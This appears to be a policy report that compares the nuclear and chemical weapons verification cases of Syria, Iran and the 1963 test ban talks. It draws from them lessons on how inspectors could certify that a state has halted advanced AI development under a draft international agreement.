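The visit was still worthwhile because it removed a suspicion that could have destroyed the Agreed Framework. Nine months had passed since the story appeared, but a state cannot easily build a reactor, remove it and erase the signs in that time, so the finding was fairly convincing for the two kinds of facility the team was looking for. It did not rule out enrichment, which needs much less space and equipment that is easier to move.

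An empty building would be weaker evidence about AI. Since one lorry can carry 500 H100s, a state could clear a small data centre within the 24 hours the draft agreement gives it before it must admit inspectors. Guards at the exits might catch the lorry, but only if they arrived before it left. Inspectors who found an empty room would want to know whether its electricity supply and cooling far exceeded what its present use required.

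### Syria's declared stock and what it left out

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. According to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, Russia and the United States pressed Syria to give up its chemical weapons to avoid American air strikes. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, took charge of the inspections.

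Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. Ships had carried all of it out of the country by June 2014, during a civil war, and other countries had finished destroying it by January 2016. The OPCW could verify this well because it knew what to expect. Inspectors weighed and sampled containers, watched them leave, and followed the contents to the plants that destroyed them.

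Destroying the 1,300 tonnes that Syria declared was an achievement, since nobody could use them again, but it gave little assurance that Syria had declared everything. If Syria had hidden an amount equal to just 1% of what it declared, it would have had 13 tonnes, enough to fill dozens of aerial bombs. The OPCW therefore set up a separate team in 2014 to look for omissions. Inspectors found traces of chemicals used to make nerve agents at a military research site where Syria had not declared any, and Syrian officials repeatedly changed their explanations. When the government fell in 2024, 19 questions about the declaration were still unresolved.

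Later attacks gave the strongest sign that the declaration was false. OPCW investigators found that in March 2017 Syrian jets dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah and a helicopter dropped chlorine on its hospital. A joint investigation with the United Nations blamed the government for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun the following month. The chlorine proved little about the declaration, because it is a common industrial chemical that any state may own. The sarin showed that Syria had either hidden some of its stock or made more. Investigators have also attributed chemical attacks to the Islamic State group.

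The threat of force also returned. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun, and struck again with Britain and France in 2018. The draft agreement's loose clause on verified surrender could lead to a similar sequence if a state gave up every chip it had declared, then trained a banned model on chips it had kept. The OPCW at least did not falsely clear Syria. It certified that the declared stock was gone but, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, never confirmed that the declaration was complete.

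### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Israel immediately bombed military sites across Syria, including places it linked to chemical weapons, and the OPCW's director general warned that such strikes could destroy evidence. The new government promised to cooperate. It has since supported 32 visits by inspectors and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to the Arms Control Association.

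Army Times reported that more than 100 sites might be connected with the programme, beyond the 26 that inspectors had known about. Even if each site had only one building, searching them all would take a long time in a country with minefields and armed groups.

In May 2026, seventeen months after Assad fell, an OPCW team found a large hidden cache in Syria's coastal and central regions. Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* reports that it held more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, ingredients for sarin, and equipment for mixing it. The bombs were of the type used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. The team also found hexamine, an additive Syrian chemists used to make sarin. Investigators had found hexamine in samples from earlier attacks and treated it as a signature of the government's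 production method.

Syria then amended its declaration to add a production facility, two storage sites, some empty munitions and a chemical for making nerve agents that inspectors had not known about, as Hammoud (2026) reported for the state news agency in *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*. In July the OPCW restored the voting rights it had taken from Syria in 2021 (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). It did so while still looking for weapons, evidently because it trusted the new government more than the old one.

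OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August. On 24 November 2026 the OPCW's director general, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states that this was the first time since 2014 that it had verified the destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria. She also said that a team had found what seemed to be more production or weapons equipment earlier that month, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026). After nearly two years of willing cooperation, the inventory was still incomplete, and OPCW investigators warn that the programme's full extent may never be known.

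### Why the three outcomes differed

South Africa had detailed records, gave inspectors wide access and wanted them to clear it. None of this was true of North Korea for the period that mattered, so comparing the two cases cannot show which factor was most important. As *Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm* observes, the IAEA also faced a different challenge in North Korea than in South Africa, where it mainly had to confirm that a programme had ended.

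South Africa's records were probably essential. If the operators had thrown them away after five years, as the rules allowed, inspectors would have had an unexplained discrepancy and only South Africa's word that poor measurement had caused it. A suspicious foreign government could have treated that discrepancy as evidence of concealment, as the United States did with Iraq's missing chemicals.

Access was just as important, but it did not have to be unlimited. South Africa withheld the names of its foreign suppliers and would not discuss the military systems that could have delivered its bombs. Kelley considers both restrictions reasonable and thinks neither hindered verification. North Korea refused access to only two sites, but they probably held the waste that would have shown how much plutonium it had made. An agency checking an AI project could likewise let a state keep many secrets,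 as long as the state shared the records of where its chips went.

Motive helps explain the records and access each government gave inspectors. South Africa's leaders had decided the bombs were a burden and hoped joining the treaty would help end their country's isolation. North Korea's leaders wanted to keep the option of building a bomb. Assad wanted to avoid air strikes, which he could do by surrendering most of his stock. Protective action resembles the threat against Syria more than anything South Africa faced. It gives a state a reason to surrender only as much as will satisfy its attackers, which may not be everything.

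Inspectors in Syria made their breakthrough only after the government changed. The new leaders had no reason to protect Assad's secrets and gained credit abroad by exposing them. But de Klerk's government disclosed South Africa's weapons programme without such a change, a year before the election that removed it from power. The draft agreement forbids states to use protective action as a pretext for regime change, but if only a new government could satisfy the inspectors, an acting state would have an incentive to install one.

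More time helped only where inspectors could use it to check the declaration. In South Africa, inspectors settled the main questions in two years. In Syria, inspectors questioned Assad's officials for ten years, but most issues remained unresolved. In North Korea, inspectors got no closer during the eight-year freeze to finding out how much plutonium the country had made before 1992.

### Physical traces and their counterparts in AI

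Inspectors in all three countries learned a great deal from materials that were difficult to fake or remove. AI leaves fewer such traces.

| Trace | What it told inspectors | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted uranium | How much enriched uranium a plant could have made | None, because training leaves no by-product to weigh |
| Electricity records | Whether a plant had run as its logs indicated | A data centre's electricity records, though they are imprecise |
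| Americium in plutonium | When chemists had separated it | None, because files do not age |
| Ink and paper | Whether the records were as old as their dates | Weak, because people can rewrite digital logs |
| Chemical traces in a building | That someone had handled undeclared material there | None after the servers have gone |
| Hexamine | Which production method had made the sarin | Partial, because similarities between models can suggest a common origin |
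| Numbers on weapon parts | Whether surviving parts matched the logbooks | Chip serial numbers |
| Tunnels and waste stores | Where to look | Large data centres, but not small ones |

Electricity records seem to be the most useful counterpart, since a state cannot train a model without power, but annual bills could not reveal one banned run hidden among permitted jobs. A run of 10^24 FLOP on H100s at half speed takes only about 560 megawatt-hours, about 0.6% of what a data centre with 10,000 of these chips uses in a year. The bills might still show that a declared data centre had done ten times the work its operator admitted to.

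Computer records also lack a natural clock, which is a bigger handicap. North Korea could not change how fast plutonium-241 decays, but anyone who controls a computer can give a file any date. A forger would still have to make thousands of log entries consistent with each other, as the South African records were, but an AI system could do much of that work.

An operator could make its logs harder to forge by regularly sending hashes of them to the agency. The agency could then check when a log was written and whether anyone had altered it since, but not whether it was true. The operator would also have to start before anyone suspected it, and a state that had a secret project or had never joined the agreement would have sent nothing.

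## Iran: an inspectors' report that ended sanctions, and inspection after air strikes

Iran is the closest precedent for coercion that ends automatically when inspectors certify compliance. On 16 January 2016 the IAEA told the UN Security Council that Iran had taken the agreed steps to limit its nuclear programme, and most UN sanctions ended that day without a vote. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed many of the sites the IAEA had been inspecting. By late November 2026 inspectors had not returned to any of the bombed sites, and the IAEA did not know what had happened to Iran's most dangerous uranium.

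### A checklist instead of a vote

Iran has always said that it enriches uranium for peaceful purposes. In resolutions passed between 2006 and 2010, the UN Security Council told Iran to stop and imposed sanctions. In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran would limit its nuclear programme and accept more inspections in return for relief from sanctions. Six days later the Security Council endorsed the deal in *Resolution 2231* (2015), which set out how the UN sanctions would end.

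Paragraph 5 of the resolution asked the IAEA to report as soon as it had verified the steps in eleven clauses of the deal. Under paragraph 7, the earlier resolutions would terminate "upon receipt by the Security Council of the report". The Council did not have to agree with the report, so no permanent member could veto the end of the sanctions, as the United States could under Resolution 687 on Iraq. The old sanctions stayed in full effect until the report arrived, as a speaker reminded the UN Security Council (2015) that September.

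| Subject | Examples of what the IAEA had to verify |
|---|---|
| Natanz enrichment plant | No more than 5,060 centrifuges installed, with the rest in monitored storage |
| Fordow enrichment plant | No enrichment, no nuclear material, and at most 1,044 centrifuges, all in one wing |
| Enriched uranium | A stock of no more than 300 kg, enriched to at most 3.67% |
| Arak reactor | The core vessel removed and its openings filled with concrete |
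| Heavy water | No more than 130 tonnes |
| Centrifuge parts | A numbered inventory of rotor tubes and bellows, and a list of every place that makes them |
| Wider access | Iran's notice that it would apply the additional protocol |

The IAEA report that ended the sanctions, *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), is five pages long. It lists 40 findings under the eleven headings, most of them about things that inspectors could count, weigh or look at. It came 180 days after the Council adopted the resolution. In that time Iran had to cut its installed centrifuges from more than 19,000 to 6,104, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Dismantling Centrifuges, IAEA Says*.

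The IAEA could work this fast partly because it did not have to show that Iran had no secret facilities. It confirmed, for example, that Iran was not enriching uranium above 3.67% "at any of its declared nuclear facilities". The report therefore covered the correctness of Iran's declarations but not their completeness. Iran also did not get full relief from sanctions. It still needed the Security Council's approval to import sensitive nuclear equipment, and a year later 23 people and 61 organisations were still on the Council's sanctions list (UN Security Council, 2017).

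An AI agreement could use the same design. For the state with 10,000 H100s, the checklist might require sealed chips, complete delivery records and resident inspectors at every declared data centre. Protective action would have to end on the day the agency reported that all this was in place. All five permanent members of the Security Council accepted such a rule when they voted for Resolution 2231 and gave up their veto over ending the sanctions. But they were ending sanctions rather than a war, and they also gave themselves a way to bring the sanctions back. Under paragraph 27 of the resolution, the deal sets no precedent for any other state, but negotiators could still copy its design.

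### Closing the question of past weapons work

The checklist covered only Iran's current programme. The IAEA also suspected that Iran had once worked on a bomb, and the JCPOA put that question on a separate timetable. Iran had until 15 October 2015 to answer the IAEA's questions, though the deal did not require its answers to be satisfactory. The IAEA had until 15 December to give its final assessment, and the six powers would then propose a resolution to the IAEA's board "with a view to closing the issue".

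The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) examined twelve areas of suspected nuclear weapons work, from detonators to computer models of a nuclear explosion. It concluded that Iran had an organisation suitable for coordinating such work until the end of 2003, and that some modelling had taken place as late as 2009. Iran denied that it had ever had a coordinated weapons programme. According to the IAEA, its director general told the board that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some technical skills.

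Iran had also altered some of the evidence. The IAEA wanted to inspect a building at the Parchin military site. Satellite images suggested that Iran had installed a large cylinder for explosives tests in the building in 2000. After the IAEA first asked for access in February 2012, Iran covered the building, replaced parts of its walls and roof, demolished five structures nearby and scraped the ground. Inspectors got inside in September 2015 and found no cylinder. Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives, but samples taken there contained no trace of them. The IAEA concluded that the changes had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened there.

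The board adopted its resolution on 15 December 2015 (UN Security Council, *Notes by the President of the Security Council for 2015*). The report that ended the sanctions followed a month later. UNSCOM had refused to clear Iraq while similar questions were open. In Iran's case, the powers made the end of sanctions depend on whether Iran was keeping to agreed limits, and treated whether it had told the truth about its past as a separate question.

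The first question came up again in 2018, when Israel revealed that its agents had taken a large archive on Iran's past weapons work from a warehouse in Tehran. Inspectors later found traces of undeclared uranium at several sites. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities, and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

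An agency certifying an AI halt would have a stronger reason to insist on answers about the past, because an old AI model can still be run if somebody kept the weights, whereas old weapons studies are of little use without uranium.

### The "broader conclusion", left for later

Resolution 2231 also refers to a much more demanding finding, the IAEA's "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful activities. To reach it, the IAEA must find no sign that the state has diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. South Africa did not receive this conclusion until 2010.

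The UN sanctions would probably never have ended if they had depended on the IAEA reaching its broader conclusion. The UN Security Council's list of reports received by May 2022 contains only regular updates on verification. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) explains that the agency cannot give credible assurance that Iran has nothing undeclared until Iran applies the additional protocol again.

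The JCPOA set a later stage, called Transition Day, which would come when the IAEA reached the broader conclusion or eight years after the deal took effect, whichever was earlier. The EU would then end more of its sanctions, the US government would seek to have its sanctions laws repealed or changed, and Iran would seek to ratify the additional protocol. The time limit protected Iran from an open-ended wait, but it also meant that Transition Day could come without the broader conclusion. The eight years ran out in October 2023, but the EU kept its remaining sanctions because Iran was by then breaking the deal.

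The IAEA was to continue inspections long after the first certificate, monitoring centrifuge parts for 20 years and uranium ore for 25, so that it could keep looking for undeclared activity after sanctions ended. The draft agreement on superintelligence has no such stages. It uses both of its tests, whether the activity has ceased and whether the threat has ended, for the same decision. Negotiators could instead require only a completed checklist to end air strikes, and something like the IAEA's broader conclusion to end special inspections.

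### How snapback reversed the veto

Governments are more willing to lift sanctions automatically if they can restore them. Resolution 2231 provided for this through a procedure diplomats called snapback. Any state in the deal could notify the Security Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it did not, the old resolutions came back into force at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

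Russia or China could veto new sanctions on Iran in an ordinary vote. But a snapback vote was on a proposal to continue the sanctions relief, so any one of the United States, Britain or France could restore the sanctions by vetoing it.

| Rule | Question before the Council | Effect of one veto |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sanctions | Should sanctions begin? | No sanctions |
| Resolution 687 on Iraq | Has Iraq met the terms for ending sanctions? | Sanctions continue |
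| Resolution 2231, inspectors' report | None | None, because sanctions end on receipt |
| Resolution 2231, snapback | Should sanctions stay lifted? | Sanctions return |

Iran had to pass 40 checks to get relief, but it could lose that relief because one government believed it had broken the deal, even without any finding from inspectors. Two provisions made this less harsh. The accuser could withdraw its complaint within the 30 days if Iran resolved the problem, and restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts that companies had already signed under the deal. The whole arrangement was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. Iran stated in advance that it would treat snapback as grounds to stop meeting its commitments.

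Thirty days would be too slow for AI. In that time, 10,000 H100s running at half speed could complete about 13 training runs of the size the draft agreement bans. An AI version of snapback would have to require the accused state to switch off its chips while the Council deliberated.

### The American exit and the return of sanctions

Inspectors kept monitoring Iran's programme closely after January 2016. The IAEA (2016) reported that Iran's stock of heavy water had reached 130.1 tonnes that November, 0.1 tonnes over the limit. Apart from such small excesses, the IAEA repeatedly found that Iran was carrying out its commitments. *Iran's Nuclear Program*, an overview of the country's legal obligations, also concluded that Iran had complied with the deal and with Resolution 2231.

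President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 anyway. He objected that its limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles. The inspectors' reports had no bearing on these objections, so they could not prevent the withdrawal. The automatic trigger had ended the UN sanctions, but the United States had only suspended many of its own through presidential waivers, which a later president could withdraw. American penalties also applied to foreign companies that traded with Iran, so Iran lost much of the deal's economic benefit while the UN sanctions were still lifted. Similarly, a state that ended its bombing after inspectors certified that AI development had stopped could find other grounds for a blockade, unless the agreement covered those too.

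Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019. In February 2021 it stopped applying the additional protocol and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors, and two months later it began enriching uranium to 60%. The United States tried to invoke snapback in 2020, but most Security Council members said it had lost that right by leaving the deal.

On 28 August 2025, two months after the air strikes, Britain, France and Germany invoked snapback, the power to restore the lifted sanctions. A resolution to keep them lifted won only four votes, and the sanctions returned at the end of September, three weeks before the power would have expired.

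Russia and China rejected the restored sanctions. They and Iran maintain that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, according to Iran Daily's *Iran vows to protect own rights against 'flawed' IAEA resolution*. The United States, Britain, France and Germany call the restored resolutions "a clear, legal and operational reality" in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement to the IAEA's board. Russia and China could not veto snapback, but they can still refuse to enforce the sanctions.

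The restored resolutions require Iran to suspend all enrichment, whereas the JCPOA allowed some. Snapback also cancelled the automatic trigger in paragraph 7. Only another Council decision can now end these sanctions, and the United States can veto it, so Iran faces the same obstacle that Iraq did.

### From the June 2025 strikes to a second war

On 12 June 2025, the day of the board's finding, Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day and the visit never took place. American aircraft struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June, and the attacks ended on 24 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing began and later withdrew all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

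Inspections partly resumed that autumn. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on new inspection procedures. The Iranian agency IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran* reported that inspectors then visited almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran. They did not get into the bombed ones. On 20 November the IAEA's board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement the same day.

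In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran replied that the site had come under illegal attack. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped once more. Since then inspectors have reached only the Bushehr power plant.

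| Declared facilities | Number | Access since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bombed plants that had held nuclear material, at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan | 7 | None |
| Khondab reactor near Arak, bombed while under construction | 1 | None |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | 1 | None, and its exact location is unknown |
| Bushehr power reactors, including two not yet in operation | 3 | Visits to the site in June and September 2026 |
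| Other undamaged facilities | 10 | Visits to some in autumn 2025, none since the second war began |

### What inspectors can no longer account for

The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, of which 440.9 kg was enriched to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% material, and the agency estimated the rest from operating records and other information. The IAEA does not say when inspectors last measured the material, but it was no later than 13 June, when inspections stopped.

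The 440.9 kg of 60% uranium contained about 265 kg of uranium-235. At 25 kg per bomb, that was enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* also gives the figure of ten. The 8 kg that inspectors had not verified contained about a fifth of a bomb's worth, so before the strikes the IAEA could account for all but a fraction of a bomb's worth of Iran's declared 60% uranium. Now it cannot tell how much of that uranium Iran has access to, which could be anything from none to enough for ten bombs.

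The agency calls this a loss of continuity of knowledge, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported in June. Inspectors who returned would have to measure what they found and ask Iran to explain any shortfall. If 40 kg were missing, it might be under a collapsed tunnel or in a warehouse in another city, and Iran would say it was under the tunnel in either case.

The IAEA has been unable to count Iran's centrifuges for longer, since inspectors lost access to the workshops that make and test them in February 2021, and it cannot estimate how many Iran has now. Not knowing the number of centrifuges or the quantity of 60% uranium is worrying because most of the enrichment needed to turn 60% uranium into weapons-grade material is already done, and a small hidden plant could finish it.

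The new plant at Isfahan might be such a plant. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnels, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but the IAEA does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Israel attacked Iran the day after Iran declared the plant. Israel had clearly prepared its campaign long before, but the timing is unlikely to have encouraged Iran to disclose the plant's location.

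### How official damage assessments differed

On the night of the American strikes, Trump announced that they had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's main enrichment facilities. Within days, the press obtained a preliminary assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's programme by a few months. The director of the CIA then said Iran would need years to rebuild key facilities, and the Pentagon later estimated a delay of one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

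None of the officials could send inspectors to check these estimates, which partly measure different things. "Obliterated" describes the damage to buildings. Rebuilding a plant the size of Natanz may take years, while assembling a few hundred surviving centrifuges somewhere else may take months.

Iran says it has stopped enriching because of the damage to Natanz and Fordow, but its uranium enriched to 60% probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Western governments and the IAEA also believed in February 2026 that most of it was intact. The bombs wrecked large, fixed machinery but probably left the small, portable material. An attack on a data centre would probably destroy the hardware but not the model weights, because they are even easier to move than uranium.

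The United States announced complete success in June 2025 and attacked Iran again eight months later. This counts against the clause in the draft agreement that lets an acting state decide for itself that a threat has abated.

### What each side says would end the threat

The United States wants Iran to give up its highly enriched uranium. In June 2026 the two countries reached a preliminary agreement to end the war, according to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). Under the agreement, Iran would at least dilute the uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. Today.Az's *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026) reported that the dilution would take place on site under IAEA supervision. Negotiators had 60 days to reach a final agreement.

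Supervised dilution would be good evidence about the uranium that Iran presented, but it would not show what had happened to any it did not present. If inspectors watched Iran dilute 400 kg, they would still have to account for about 41 kg, roughly enough for one bomb.

The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reported that Grossi said the agreement required access for inspectors, but that Iran insisted key sites would stay closed until a final deal. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) also proved too optimistic, at least about the bombed sites. By September the United States and Iran were close to open hostilities again. The Associated Press (2026) reported that American forces had destroyed five Iranian oil tankers in a week and that Iran had hit American targets in Jordan.

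On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to three to refer Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to the Washington Examiner's *IAEA reports Iran nuclear program to UN Security Council*. The board had delayed the referral for more than a year to give Iran time to cooperate. FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026) said Russia and China were unlikely to support new penalties. Iran rejected the referral as political and unlawful, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026).

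Besides their conditions on the uranium, the four Western governments want access to the bombed sites, a full account of nuclear material, answers about past undeclared activities, the additional protocol and a halt to enrichment. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister at the time of the 2025 strikes, called for Iran to dismantle its entire enrichment programme. A possible compromise is to return to the JCPOA's enrichment limit of 3.67%. *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relayed a report in November that Qatar and Pakistan had proposed this, but neither the United States nor Iran appears to have confirmed it.

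Iran denies wanting a bomb and says it is the one being threatened. In February 2026 it told the IAEA that past attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to give access, and asked for it immediately (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). The IAEA's next report, in November, was more conciliatory and encouraged "incremental steps" towards normal inspections (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). At the board's meeting on 19 November, the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

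Western governments thus want evidence before they drop their threats, while Iran wants the threats dropped before it provides any. The draft agreement on superintelligence could produce the same deadlock, because protective action may continue until the certificate arrives. Negotiators could add a pause in that action that began when the target state admitted inspectors and ended if it expelled them. The state would then gain something from cooperating even before the agency reached a conclusion.

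### Whether force destroys the evidence of its own success

Iran's case supports the claim that military force can destroy the knowledge needed to confirm that it worked. In early June 2025, inspectors were visiting the enrichment plants and had measured almost all of the declared 60% enriched uranium. They have seen none of that uranium since the air strikes. The strikes also allowed Iran to cite security as a reason for keeping inspectors out.

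Supporters of the strikes can reply that the strikes were meant to destroy capability and did so. They destroyed or badly damaged three working enrichment plants. Enough uranium for ten nuclear weapons is less dangerous in a blocked tunnel than beside thousands of spinning centrifuges, even if inspectors can't measure it in the tunnel. The IAEA's knowledge was also incomplete before the attack. Its inspectors had not seen the centrifuge workshops for four years, and on 12 June its board found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material.

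They can also blame Iran for much of the access inspectors have lost since. The four governments point out that the IAEA sees no technical or nuclear safety reason to keep inspectors out of the damaged sites. Iran let inspectors into undamaged facilities in the autumn of 2025, then ended that arrangement because of a resolution, not a new attack. But a government that uses force has to expect a reaction like this, so the strikes are still partly responsible for the loss of access.

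The strikes probably reduced Iran's nuclear capability, but they certainly made it harder to establish how much remained. A government that only wants to delay a programme may accept that uncertainty in return for the damage, because it can strike again when it sees signs of rebuilding. The uncertainty is a bigger problem for an agency that has to certify a halt, because it needs to know what survived.

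Force might delay an AI project longer than it delayed Iran's nuclear program, because Iran makes its own centrifuges, while few states can make advanced AI chips. But inspectors could also lose more of their knowledge of what remains. Uranium under rubble stays radioactive and measurable, so they may still recover and weigh it, which they could not do with copied model weights.

An acting state can limit this loss by letting inspectors record as much as possible before it attacks. If Israel had waited for the visit planned for 13 June 2025, the IAEA might now know the location of the plant it has been trying to find since. But Israel may have judged that it would lose the element of surprise by waiting.

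## How much proof is enough: the nuclear test ban talks and the AI debate

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviets offered at most three on-site inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer left underground testing legal. Governments deciding whether an AI project had stopped would also have to agree on how much doubt they could accept.

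### What seismologists could and could not tell

Outsiders could detect tests in the air or the sea from the debris, sound and radio waves they produced. A test buried deeply enough to trap its debris gave off only seismic waves, as earthquakes do. The experts who met in Geneva in 1958 accepted one way of telling the two apart, which was to check whether the ground first moved up or down. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, while an earthquake should make it first move down at some of them. But background noise often hid the first movement, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996). Somebody would therefore have to visit the site of an unexplained event and look for signs of a test.

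Estimates of how many earthquakes would be indistinguishable from nuclear tests were mostly guesswork, because only one contained underground test had taken place before the Geneva meeting. In 1959 Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look the same as a 5-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero.

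Part of the error came from the formula for converting the strength of a seismic signal into the size of a bomb. American experts used *m* = 3.9 + (2/3) log *Y*, where *m* is the seismic magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons, so a magnitude of 4.75 implied 19 kilotons. Later measurements at the main Soviet test site, which has different geology, gave *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*. The same magnitude there meant only 2.5 kilotons, so instruments could detect much smaller Soviet tests than the Americans had thought.

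Sceptics also worried about deliberate concealment. Albert Latter of RAND calculated in 1959 that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity could weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300. An official panel thought a factor of ten more likely. American researchers then planned a cavity for a small trial explosion, but by 1965 they had spent more than $3.2 million and had not begun to build it.

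### Why neither three nor seven was a scientific result

The United States asked for about 20 inspections a year in 1960. It lowered this to eight to ten in late 1962 and to seven by February 1963, according to a chronology in Time. Better earthquake records justified some of this reduction by cutting the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. American officials expected instruments to leave only 10 to 15 events a year unexplained, but no measurement could show how many of those inspectors needed to visit.

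Suppose there are 12 unexplained events in a year, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test site. They have a 58% chance of catching the test with seven inspections and a 25% chance with three. If three of the 12 events are secret tests, the chance of catching at least one rises to 95% with seven inspections and 62% with three. A seismologist who worked out these figures still could not say whether a 25% risk of exposure would deter Khrushchev.

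The bargaining was muddled. In December 1962 Khrushchev accepted what he took to be an American offer of two to four inspections. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, insisted that he had said eight to ten in conversations held without an interpreter. *Summary of Print Volume VII*, from the US State Department's Office of the Historian, adds that Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections were necessary. Khrushchev often said that more than three would amount to spying. Kennedy also needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and Richards and Zavales doubt that he could have won them for a complete ban even if Moscow had agreed to his number.

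In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. The negotiators then settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which removed the need for on-site inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. The treaty does not mention verification. Over the next three decades, governments carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

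A better way to tell earthquakes from explosions came just too late for the test ban talks. In 1963 seismologists reported that earthquakes produce surface waves five to ten times stronger than those of comparable explosions. By the late 1960s this and other improvements had given the United States the monitoring capability it had wanted in 1963. AI inspectors should not count on detection getting easier in the same way. The seismic signal from a 5-kiloton bomb does not shrink over time, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing power a dangerous model needs, and therefore the size of the building needed to house it.

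### What counts as adequate verification

The strictest standard requires detecting every violation. An American participant in the test ban talks told ADST (2016), which collects diplomats' oral histories, that Washington wanted on-site inspection "to be foolproof". Although this standard appeals to anyone who shares the drafters' fears, an agency that applied it to AI could never certify that development had stopped, because no search can rule out 16 chips in a cellar.

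Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, defended a looser standard during Senate hearings on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) quotes him as saying that verification is effective if it detects any "militarily significant" violation "in time to respond effectively" and so denies the violator the benefit of cheating. Nitze conceded that the Soviet Union might hide some missiles. According to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, a press report of the hearings, he argued that a hidden force large enough to matter would be costly and risky to keep, and would become less reliable because the Soviets could not test-fire the missiles. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that inspectors should also be able to detect patterns of marginal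 violations.

People who accept Nitze's standard can still disagree about whether a violation is significant. For example, the Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of an earlier treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* listed it among the most serious Soviet violations. Hafemeister, who worked on arms control for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, agrees that the radar was illegal but thinks it had no military significance.

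Nitze's standard would be hard to meet for AI if the dangerous amount of computing is close to the draft agreement's limit. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could pass that limit within days, and once its operators had copied the model, destroying the cluster would not deny them the benefit. They could also test the model indoors, without anything as visible as a missile launch. If only a training run the size of Grok 4's were dangerous, the same cluster would need years to complete one, and inspectors would have that long to find it.

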